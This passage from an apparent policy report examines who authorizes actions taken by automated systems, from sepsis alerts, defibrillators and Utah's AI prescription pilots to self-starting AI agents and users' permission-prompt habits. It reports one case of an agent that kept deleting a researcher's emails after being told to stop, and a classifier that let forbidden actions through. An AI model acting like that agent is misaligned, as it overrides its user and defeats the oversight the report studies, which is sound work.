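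The choice of threshold matters as much. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, its physicians would have received fewer alerts and missed many more of the cases the model could detect. Also, 30% of Michigan's patients with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before the blood test that the model needs for a reliable prediction.

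Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version reduced deaths. In the SCREEN trial, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues investigated whether a much simpler alert did so at five Saudi hospitals. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Wards switched in random order from silent alerts to visible ones between 2019 and 2021.

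Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of the 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of the 30,613 on wards with silent ones. But after adjustment for the period and for differences between wards, patients with visible alerts were 15% less likely to die. The adjustment is reasonable, because wards switched from silent to visible alerts at different times and the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through the trial. About 12% of patients in the visible group had COVID-19 on admission, more than twice the share in the silent group. Still, the whole benefit depends on the statistical model used, and a different model might produce a different result.

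The visible alerts may also have caused harm. After adjustment, patients in that group had higher rates of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, and more of them started treatment to replace kidney function. But the group also needed less medication to raise blood pressure and had fewer new infections with drug-resistant bacteria, so not all the results suggest overtreatment.

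The evidence that alerts speed up treatment is more consistent. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomized trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3 when the record displayed a warning and the software also notified a pharmacist. Alerts save less time where clinicians already act quickly. In a Thai hospital, an alert cut the median wait from 50 minutes to 46.

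*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts. Studies that compare a hospital before and after it installs a system can exaggerate the benefit, because care may have been improving already. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, which used records from 718,000 patients in England's National Health Service, found that mortality fell at all three hospital groups that introduced a sepsis screening tool, but after adjustment for earlier trends the reduction was significant at only two.

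In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS for sale. Bayesian Health (2026), the company that sells it, called this the first clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* repeated the finding that patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on TREWS alerts. That figure comes from the 2022 comparison between prompt and slower responses, which was not a randomized trial.

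### Treatment still needs an order

These sepsis systems can calculate a new score every 15 minutes without anyone's approval, but they don't treat patients. Someone authorized to prescribe must still order the antibiotics, and the order takes the same form as it would if the physician had suspected sepsis first. Hospitals have avoided part of the problem in New Orleans because they require approval only for the response to an alert.

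In the SCREEN trial, physicians do not seem to have treated every alert as an instruction. On wards with visible alerts, they acknowledged alerts for 72% of the patients who set one off. But within 12 hours, only 14% of those patients had a blood test for lactate, a common check for sepsis, and 14% received intravenous fluids. When the alerts were silent, the figures were 10% and 7%.

At least two things could explain the gap between acknowledging an alert and acting on it. Physicians may have examined their patients and decided that they did not need these measures, perhaps because the patients had already had them. Or they may have clicked just to clear the screen. An acknowledgement proves that somebody responded to the alert, but not that they considered the patient.

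### When the order is already filled in

Alerts differ in how much they leave the physician to decide. Suppose a patient is breathing fast and has low blood pressure because of heart failure. If the alert only warns of possible sepsis, the physician has to consider whether there is an infection, then choose the tests, drug, dose and amount of fluid. If it recommends antibiotics and fluids, the physician starts from a plan. If it opens a form with the blood tests, antibiotics and fluids already selected, the physician can authorize them all with one signature, including fluids that could be dangerous for this patient.

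The signature may have the same legal force in each case, but the physician has done much less of the thinking in the last one. The experiments on automation bias described earlier suggest that people who see a machine's answer first often fail to correct its errors. A pre-filled form adds a practical reason to agree, because changing the order takes more work than signing it.

This conflicts with what makes decision support effective. In the trials that Kawamoto and colleagues reviewed, systems that recommended an action had a success rate 35 percentage points higher than those that only assessed the patient. They concluded that a good system must "minimise the effort required by clinicians to receive and act on" its recommendations. But an approval rule works partly because it requires effort, and if a hospital makes correct alerts effortless to act on, clinicians can act on false ones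 just as easily.

Pre-filled orders can still be safer than a blank form, because pharmacists can work out and check standard doses in advance, while a tired physician typing a dose may get it wrong. In effect, the hospital authorizes the form's contents once, and the physician authorizes their use for each patient. This division makes sense for a standard antibiotic dose but less sense for fluids, because the right amount of fluid depends on facts about the patient that the form's designers could not have known.

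A hospital could therefore fill in the routine parts and leave the physician to enter the rest, and it might not lose much by doing so. Kawamoto and colleagues also examined whether clinicians could carry out a recommendation simply by noting their agreement, but this was not one of the four features that independently predicted success. This is only weak evidence, because 70 trials may have been too few to detect a small effect.

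Hospitals often lack the figures that would show how independent these orders are. Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician opened the set of orders it suggested, even if they then changed or cancelled some of them. It would be more useful to know how often physicians sign a pre-filled form unchanged, especially for patients who turn out not to have sepsis. Those patients make up at least 74% of the people Epic's second model flags. If physicians signed the same orders for them as for patients with sepsis, the physicians' approval would add very little.

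### When ignoring an alert creates a record

Hospitals in the SCREEN trial expected nurses and physicians to acknowledge each alert and document their response, according to NEJM Journal Watch. A physician who decides against treatment therefore has to explain why or leave a visible gap in the record.

Kawamoto and colleagues found that systems that prompted clinicians to record a reason for rejecting advice had a success rate 41 percentage points higher than systems that let them bypass it without giving one. Having to give a reason may have made clinicians reconsider good advice, but it may also have made agreeing the quicker option.

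These hospital systems reverse the usual burden of authorization by requiring a reason from the person who declines to act. The FBI's query rules and Form 357 in New Orleans require one from the person who wants to act. The hospitals' approach is sensible when the advice is nearly always right, as with a reminder about a vaccine the patient has missed. It is harder to defend for a sepsis alert that is wrong about three times out of four at best, because having to justify inaction pressures physicians to give antibiotics to people who do not need them. A hospital could reduce the imbalance by asking for a few words in either case, such as the likely source of infection if the physician starts treatment.

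Clinicians often give little explanation for overriding an alert. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the most common reasons included "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%. The hospitals offered a menu of reasons, as the FBI once did for its searches.

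But even a short reason can help improve the alerts, as well as assign blame, if someone acts on it. If a physician records that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble, the hospital can stop showing the warning about that combination for that patient. If a physician promises to monitor a patient, the hospital can check whether the patient had the necessary tests.

Physicians' responses also affect how accurate an alert appears to be. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics and the patient's organs had begun to fail. If an alert leads a physician to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, that patient can count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Physicians' orders therefore become weaker evidence of an alert's accuracy as physicians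 follow its suggestions more readily. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the risk of such errors and point out that the sepsis rate did not change noticeably when the new version arrived. But these hospitals had been using the old version's alerts until then, so the earlier rate may have included the same error.

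## Who authorizes treatment when medical software or a device acts by itself?

When software flags a hospital patient for sepsis, somebody must sign an order for that patient before staff give antibiotics. Staff can give other treatments under a standing order, in which a physician approves in advance what they may do for any patient who meets written criteria. Implanted defibrillators and insulin pumps work in much the same way, except that a machine gives the treatment instead of a nurse. In January 2026, Utah began testing whether AI software could renew prescriptions on similar terms.

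### How a standing order works

Immunize.org, an American vaccination charity, publishes a standing order for flu vaccines that clinics can adapt and sign. The order has the same basic parts as the settings of an implanted defibrillator, a device that monitors the heartbeat and treats dangerously fast rhythms.

| Part | Flu vaccination order | Implanted defibrillator |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Adults who have not had this season's vaccine | A heart rate above a set limit for a set time |
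| Exclusions | People who had a severe allergic reaction to an earlier dose | Fast rhythms that the software attributes to the heart's upper chambers |
| Permitted action | One dose of a listed vaccine | Bursts of rapid pacing, or shocks of a set strength |
| Duty to report | The nurse records the dose and reports harmful reactions | The device stores a record of each episode for the clinic |
| Review date | An expiry date written on the order | Regular check-ups, but no expiry date |

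The physician signs the vaccination order without considering any particular patient. The nurse considers each patient, but only has to answer a few factual questions, such as whether the patient has ever reacted badly to the vaccine.

A 2004 trial by Paul Dexter and colleagues compared this arrangement with individual approval. A computer identified hospital patients who were due a vaccine, then either prompted the physician to order it or sent the order straight to a nurse under a standing order. Among eligible patients, 42% got the flu vaccine under the standing order, compared with 30% when a physician had to approve it. For the pneumococcal vaccine, the figures were 51% and 31%. Few adults have a medical reason to avoid these vaccines, so although some physicians may have had good reasons not to vaccinate, requiring individual approval probably prevented many more useful vaccinations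 than harmful ones.

### Defibrillator settings and the MADIT-RIT trial

A physician authorizes a defibrillator's shocks in advance by choosing how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before the device treats it. Nobody can approve a shock when it happens, because a patient whose heart has stopped pumping may lose consciousness within seconds. If the rate is set too low, the device may treat a harmless rhythm, such as a racing heart during exercise. An unnecessary shock is painful and may be dangerous.

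In 2012 Arthur Moss and colleagues published MADIT-RIT, a trial of these settings in 1,500 patients who were at high risk of a dangerous rhythm but had not yet had one. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to one of three programmes and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. Boston Scientific, which made the devices, paid for the trial.

| Programme | When the device began treatment | Patients given an inappropriate treatment | Deaths |
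|---|---|---:|---:|
| Conventional (514 patients) | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | 20% | 34 (7%) |
| High-rate (500 patients) | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% | 16 (3%) |
| Delayed (486 patients) | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% | 21 (4%) |

Treatments include shocks and rapid pacing, which patients often don't feel. Even treatments for rhythms the device is meant to treat fell from 22% of patients under the conventional programme to 9% and 6% under the others. Many of these rhythms apparently stop by themselves if the device waits.

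The fall in deaths was statistically significant for the high-rate programme but narrowly missed significance for the delayed one. There were only 71 deaths in the trial, so the size of the benefit and the reason for it are uncertain. The evidence for a fall in inappropriate treatments is much clearer.

Before the trial, conventional settings were normal practice. Yet that choice, made once in a clinic, exposed about one patient in five to a treatment they did not need. Whoever sets the threshold largely decides whether the device delivers each later shock, and that is the manufacturer if the physician leaves the factory settings in place.

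### What an insulin pump decides

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood sugar, but too much can cause them to lose consciousness. An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to a pump. Every few minutes, software predicts the patient's glucose level and raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin.

With most such systems, the patient gives per-decision authorization for the largest doses and standing authorization for hundreds of small ones. Before lunch, for example, they estimate the carbohydrate in the meal, check the dose the pump suggests and approve it. The software makes the smaller adjustments between meals and overnight, using insulin settings that the patient and clinician chose earlier.

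Sue Brown and colleagues tested one of these systems in a six-month randomized trial, published in 2019. The 112 people who used it increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71% of the day, while the 56 who used a sensor and an ordinary pump stayed at about 59%. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

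One person using the automated system developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after a problem with the equipment that carries insulin into the body. The software can direct the pump to deliver more insulin, but if the tube is blocked, the patient has to notice and replace it. The software also cannot remove insulin already delivered, so it has to limit each dose in case the sensor is wrong or the patient is about to go running.

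### An eye test with no specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina before a person notices any loss of sight. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system that could screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

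The patient or clinic asks for this test, so it is query-driven, but the software makes a judgment that used to require a specialist. Its authorization excludes people who already have symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, and those who have had certain eye treatments.

Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Experts at an independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The software detected 87% of people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the rest. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, and 100 of them have more than mild disease. The software refers 87 of those 100, along with about 80 of the other 900. The 13 people it misses are told to come back in a year.

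About half of its referrals would therefore be false, much like the street camera's alerts, but a false referral leads to an unnecessary eye examination, not a police stop. The 13 missed cases are more serious, although some of these people might otherwise have had no eye test. The company accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association supports this approach because the developer is best placed to prevent such errors.

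### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah went further and let software authorize treatment. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, which offers an AI health assistant, and the service started in January 2026. State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state would not enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months while the company tested automatic prescription renewals.

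A patient running out of blood pressure tablets first proves their identity and photographs the bottle. The software checks a national prescription network in case a physician has since changed the dose. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If everything fits the guidelines, the software authorizes another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. If the answers conflict or suggest a complication, it must pass the case to a physician. The patient can ask for a human at any point, and a pharmacist who has doubts can refer the renewal to a physician.

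The software is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counted 192 eligible drugs, including treatments for diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. The state has since removed butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence and is used in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug.

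In one pilot, physicians check less as time goes on. Utah used a similar plan for Nolla Health, whose software can write first-time prescriptions for acne creams. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the terms of the Nolla pilot, which started in September.

| Physician's role | Doctronic renewals, original agreement | Nolla Health acne prescriptions |
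|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

The first row is per-decision authorization, and the others are standing authorization with different amounts of checking. Utah later made Doctronic's first step stricter. Physicians must now approve 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must agree, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The change is sensible because the original 250 patients could nearly all have been taking common blood pressure drugs.

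Even 250 prescription renewals are too few to rule out rare errors. If reviewers find no serious mistakes among them, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.2%. If they find none in 1,250, the upper limit falls to about 0.24%.

### The dispute over who should approve the pilot

Utah's office of AI policy and its licensing division signed the agreement with Doctronic. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme.

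The state refused to suspend the Doctronic program. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. Its main argument was that a physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That argument was good in April, but it will not apply once the software sends renewals by itself. OAIP has since set up a working group with the board, where physicians can regularly comment on new proposals.

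### The early results

In August, while Doctronic was still in its first phase, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the first five months of results. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases. At least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations, based on the information the software had gathered.

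If these rates continued in the second phase, 1,000 requests would produce about 720 automatic renewals. A physician would question about 65 of them, and a second physician would share the doubts about roughly 20. Under the agreement, physicians would still review all of these cases, but only after the prescription had gone to the pharmacy. (Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in this phase, which would catch far fewer.)

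Most of these renewals would probably do little harm. In an early update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that the company, in its own analyses, rated the disagreements between software and physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

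The reviewers worked for Doctronic and were checking a decision the software had already made, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. The state has started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but two physicians can agree and both be wrong. The eye screening trial was a harder test because it checked the software's results against better images rather than another opinion based on the same information.

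Utah has also set different standards for different companies. For its second pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physician agreement on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% is well below both thresholds, although the two pilots may count agreement differently.

### Who is liable for a harmful renewal?

A licensed physician's name appears on every prescription. According to the FAQ, this physician approves each one "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". Such a protocol is a standing order. The company must carry insurance for the AI's errors or set aside its own money for claims, and patients can still sue.

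The FAQ also says that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the agreement, under which the state will not enforce several conduct rules against a physician merely for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal, as long as that physician has no direct contact with the patient. The waiver is understandable, since few physicians would lend their names to decisions they had not made if they could lose their licences over them. But it leaves lawsuits as the main way to hold the named physician responsible for an automatic renewal, and courts have not settled how that liability works. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello says judges have considered few such claims.

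### When the FDA regulates medical software

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so the FDA does not review it. To qualify for this exemption, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them and so need not rely mainly on the software. It also must not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body.

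A program that lists treatments for high blood pressure, with the guideline and patient data behind each, could be exempt from classification as a medical device. The eye screening system is a device because it analyses images and nobody reviews its conclusion. Defibrillators and automated insulin systems are also devices.

In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA applies the same reasoning to urgent decisions. A clinician warned of a possible stroke has little time to examine how the software reached that warning, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions still counts as a device even if it shows its reasons. The FDA's clearance of the TREWS sepsis system fits this approach. The guidance is less strict about software that offers a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device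 rules.

This division makes sense because a clinician's check of each recommendation can replace federal review, and when nobody has time to check, the regulator examines the product beforehand. But the test only requires that a clinician be able to review the reasoning, and the hospital evidence shows that clinicians who have time to check may still click through without doing so.

Prescription software is hard to classify under this scheme. As long as a physician approves each renewal, Doctronic could argue that its software only supports that physician. That argument becomes much weaker once renewals go straight to the pharmacy without a professional reviewing the recommendation first. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's similar system is a device that needed FDA review, and whether federal law lets an AI tool prescribe at all. Utah says its agreements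 do not interfere with the FDA's powers. In July an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press (2026) that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots.

### When is advance approval enough?

A standing authorization is easiest to defend when the permitted action is narrow. The nurse with a flu vaccination order can give one injection, and Nolla's software can choose only from approved acne treatments. But a narrow action can still do serious damage, as a defibrillator's shock can, so it also matters whether anyone can undo a mistake. Permission may also widen. Utah went from allowing renewals to allowing first prescriptions in about nine months, and has asked its medical board to help assess around 40 more proposals. Mello warned of this kind of "scope creep". Utah at least requires a separate agreement for each company, so officials must decide on each expansion.

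Advance approval also depends on knowing enough about the patient. A pill bottle shows what a physician once prescribed, but not what has happened to the patient since. Flecainide can steady an irregular heartbeat, but in a 1980s trial it increased deaths among people who had had a heart attack. Renewing a prescription that was once safe could therefore be dangerous if the patient has since had a heart attack and does not mention it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to see the patient's existing health record, and the slides for the board later listed better access to records among the pilot's improvements. An insulin system has much more recent information, but even a five-minute-old glucose reading does not show that the patient is about to eat.

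Testing can establish a system's error rate only for the settings and patients tested. Physicians judged 31% of Doctronic's clinical escalations to be overly cautious, and the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help many patients, but the 91% agreement rate was measured before any such change. As with the defibrillators, a small threshold change could alter thousands of later decisions. Testing with honest patients also reveals little about how the system handles people who lie to get a drug. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when they tried to misuse Doctronic's system, though the state concluded that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

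Patients in all these cases can usually consent, unlike passers-by scanned by a police camera. Doctronic must tell patients they are dealing with AI and get their agreement before it considers renewing a prescription. But someone who cannot get an appointment before their tablets run out may have little choice. Consent can also become outdated. A person who accepts a defibrillator at 60 may no longer want its shocks when dying of cancer at 75, but the device can keep delivering them in the patient's last hours unless somebody asks the patient and switches them off.

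## What becomes of user approval when AI agents start tasks themselves?

An insulin pump with standing authorization can only deliver insulin, but an AI agent connected to someone's email and bank account can do much of what that person does online. The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, which is little use when an agent starts work while nobody is there to answer. Many users who are there approve prompts without reading them or have turned them off.

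### How an agent comes to start a task

An agent can act without a new request in several ways. A schedule starts it at a set time, and an event trigger starts it when something happens, such as an email arriving. With periodic wake-ups, the agent checks every half hour, for example, whether anything needs doing. With a long-running goal, the user makes one request and the agent keeps choosing tasks until it reaches the goal. Schedules and triggers determine in advance when the agent starts, but at each wake-up the agent judges whether to do anything, which is closer to what researchers call proactive.

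OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, supports all of these. According to its *Automation* documentation, a user can have the agent send a report at 9 a.m., check an inbox every 30 minutes or start work when an email arrives from a permitted sender. Setup also creates one periodic check by default, so the agent may start running on its own even if the user never writes a schedule.

OpenClaw users tell their agent what it may do by writing standing orders in a text file that it reads at the start of every session. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* says that each order grants "permanent operating authority" for a type of work. The order sets out the scope, the triggers, the actions that need approval, and when the agent should stop and ask. It resembles a clinic's standing order for flu vaccines, but the template has no expiry date. The documentation instead advises users to review the agent's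 logs every week.

One sample order, for social media posts, requires the owner to review everything for 30 days and then gives the agent "standing approval", even if it has written only three posts or the owner has rejected half of them. In Utah's prescription pilots, by contrast, authority grows with the number of cases reviewed.

In version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw's developers removed an experimental feature that found follow-up tasks in a user's conversations and raised them later. Users must now create their own reminders, so each job again begins with the user's decision.

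Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run self-starting tasks called routines. A routine is a saved prompt with access to chosen code and services. It runs on Anthropic's computers, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is closed, as *Automate work with routines* explains. *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of a routine that takes the top bug from a team's list at 2 a.m. every night, attempts a fix and submits a draft.

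*Claude Code Routines*, a user's published notes on the product, adds that a routine runs commands and uses connected services without asking for approval. The developer's decision to create the routine therefore replaces all the approval prompts that an ordinary session might show. In the 2 a.m. example, a developer still decides whether to accept the draft, so some of the approval now applies to the agent's result instead of its steps. Reviewing the result works for code, which can stay in a draft until morning, but not for a message or payment that has already been sent.

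### An invoice that arrives at night

Suppose a café owner sets up an agent to watch the café's inbox and pay its bills.

| When | What happens | What the owner has authorized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | The owner connects the agent to the café's email and bank account | Access to both, until the owner withdraws it |
| 1 October | The owner writes an order: pay invoices of up to £500 from regular suppliers, and ask about the rest | Every future payment that fits the description |
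| 14 November, 3:10 a.m. | An email arrives and starts the agent | Nothing new |
| 3:11 a.m. | The agent takes the email for a £420 invoice from the coffee supplier | Nothing new |
| 3:12 a.m. | The agent pays | This payment, if the agent has understood the email correctly |
| 8 a.m. | The owner reads a summary | Nothing new; the owner can only dispute the payment or try to get the money back |

When the owner paid bills by hand, they would probably have noticed if the coffee had never arrived or the supplier's bank details had changed. The October order authorizes a type of payment but does not cover either problem, and the agent decides whether each email qualifies.

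The supplier also decides when the agent starts, because the supplier's email triggers it. Limiting the trigger to permitted senders, as OpenClaw allows, stops strangers from starting the agent but doesn't show that a supplier's bill is correct. OpenClaw's own sample order for finance is more cautious than the café owner's and doesn't mention making payments. Under the sample order, the agent can sort transactions and write reports, but it must alert the owner at once to any item over $500 and get approval for its recommendations.

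An order in a text file is also only an instruction, which the model may not follow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on after she told it to stop. But if the café's bank refuses any payment over £500, that limit holds even if the agent misreads the order. OpenClaw supports similar limits through plug-ins that can intercept an agent's actions, but the user has to install one.

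### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

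Users grant agents full automatic approval more often as they gain experience. New users do so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers research that Anthropic published in February 2026. A summary by jc-aiwiki puts the share at over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions.

Anthropic thought the gradual rise suggested "a steady accumulation of trust", according to the text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It also noted that the default settings required approval of every action, so some users may simply have been adjusting the product to suit them. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have been readier to approve actions automatically from the start. The data covered only people who had signed up after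 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) gives the best account of how people handle individual prompts. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved by default.

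People were more careful when more was at stake. About 77% gave extra attention to requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, so the café owner would be doing something that most of these practitioners rule out. But the study relies on what volunteers said about themselves, and people may overstate how carefully they read.

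### Fatigue or justified trust?

A high approval rate can result from either fatigue or justified trust. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9% of prompts, while a user who never reads them approves 100%. Telling the two apart requires knowing what users do when a request is dangerous.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command while working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

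The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, since seeing more prompts gave the testers no good reason to trust a plainly dangerous command. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue cannot explain why about 83% approved the command early on. Some may not have understood it, and others may not have cared because the project and the computer were not theirs. People might be more careful with their own files.

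Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. This shows that users don't accept everything, but it is weak evidence of fatigue, because users naturally want to change a draft such as a plan, and most permission requests are probably for routine commands that deserve approval.

Some evidence also suggests that users' trust was reasonable. As users gained experience, they interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. People who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to do that. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong, though they may also have been setting harder tasks that needed more correction.

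In a study by Salerno and colleagues, about a third of practitioners said they oversaw an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, and 42% sometimes skipped its reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones and "stopped caring". This reaction was partly sensible, because similar requests had been harmless before, but it was also partly inattention, which can let a different request through.

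These data show that both fatigue and trust exist, but not how many automatic approvals come from each. Salerno and colleagues warn designers that when a system learns from past approvals, some of those may have come from people in a hurry who clicked "allow" just to finish.

The encouraging figures on interruption also apply only to people who are present. Automatic approval may be reasonable for experienced users because they are in the habit of interrupting the agent, but nobody is there to interrupt a routine that the agent starts by itself at 2 a.m.

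### Rules that users write in advance

A user who will be absent could decide beforehand which actions to allow. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and the tasks that followed. The assigned tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

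One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Before the day began, the third group set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

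| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Rules written in advance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action and 14.5 points less than those who had the model's help. Only the 20-point difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

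The main reason is that participants left most decisions until the assistant asked. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. If these participants had approved actions as rarely as the people who saw every action, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, no less than that group did.

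It is unclear why they approved so much more. Those who most disliked having an assistant read private information may have chosen "never" for it, leaving more relaxed people to answer those prompts. But that cannot explain the purchases, because 31 of the 35 chose "ask" for spending money. Of those 31, 61% approved the lounge pass, compared with 32% of those asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already been careful.

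Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, because a traveller can decide to buy a lounge pass that the original task did not mention. But before the simulation, Yan had asked participants whether the assistant should be able to take certain actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later received a prompt for that action, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it.

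The simulation involved no real money or data, and Yan added people to the third group after the original random assignment, though the result was similar among those assigned at random. The categories were very broad. A café owner who wants the agent to pay the bills cannot sensibly choose "never" for spending money, but "allow" would cover far more than bills. A narrower rule might be easier to commit to, such as allowing payments to the coffee supplier up to its usual monthly bill.

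"Ask" is even less useful for an agent that works at night, because either the task waits until morning or the prompt wakes the owner, who approves it half asleep.

Plain-language rules also need software that can tell which actions they cover. Yan built a classifier that sorted agents' tools by their descriptions. When a simulated user set "never" for a type of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools of that type. An agent may therefore still delete a file after its user has forbidden it to delete anything.

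### Goals, limits and automated checks

Users can also approve a stated goal instead of responding to prompts. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, describes a user who approves "Book my travel for the upcoming conference". Software then turns this into narrow permissions, such as searching for flights and paying for one. The user makes a single decision in words they understand, but the software decides which actions the goal covers.

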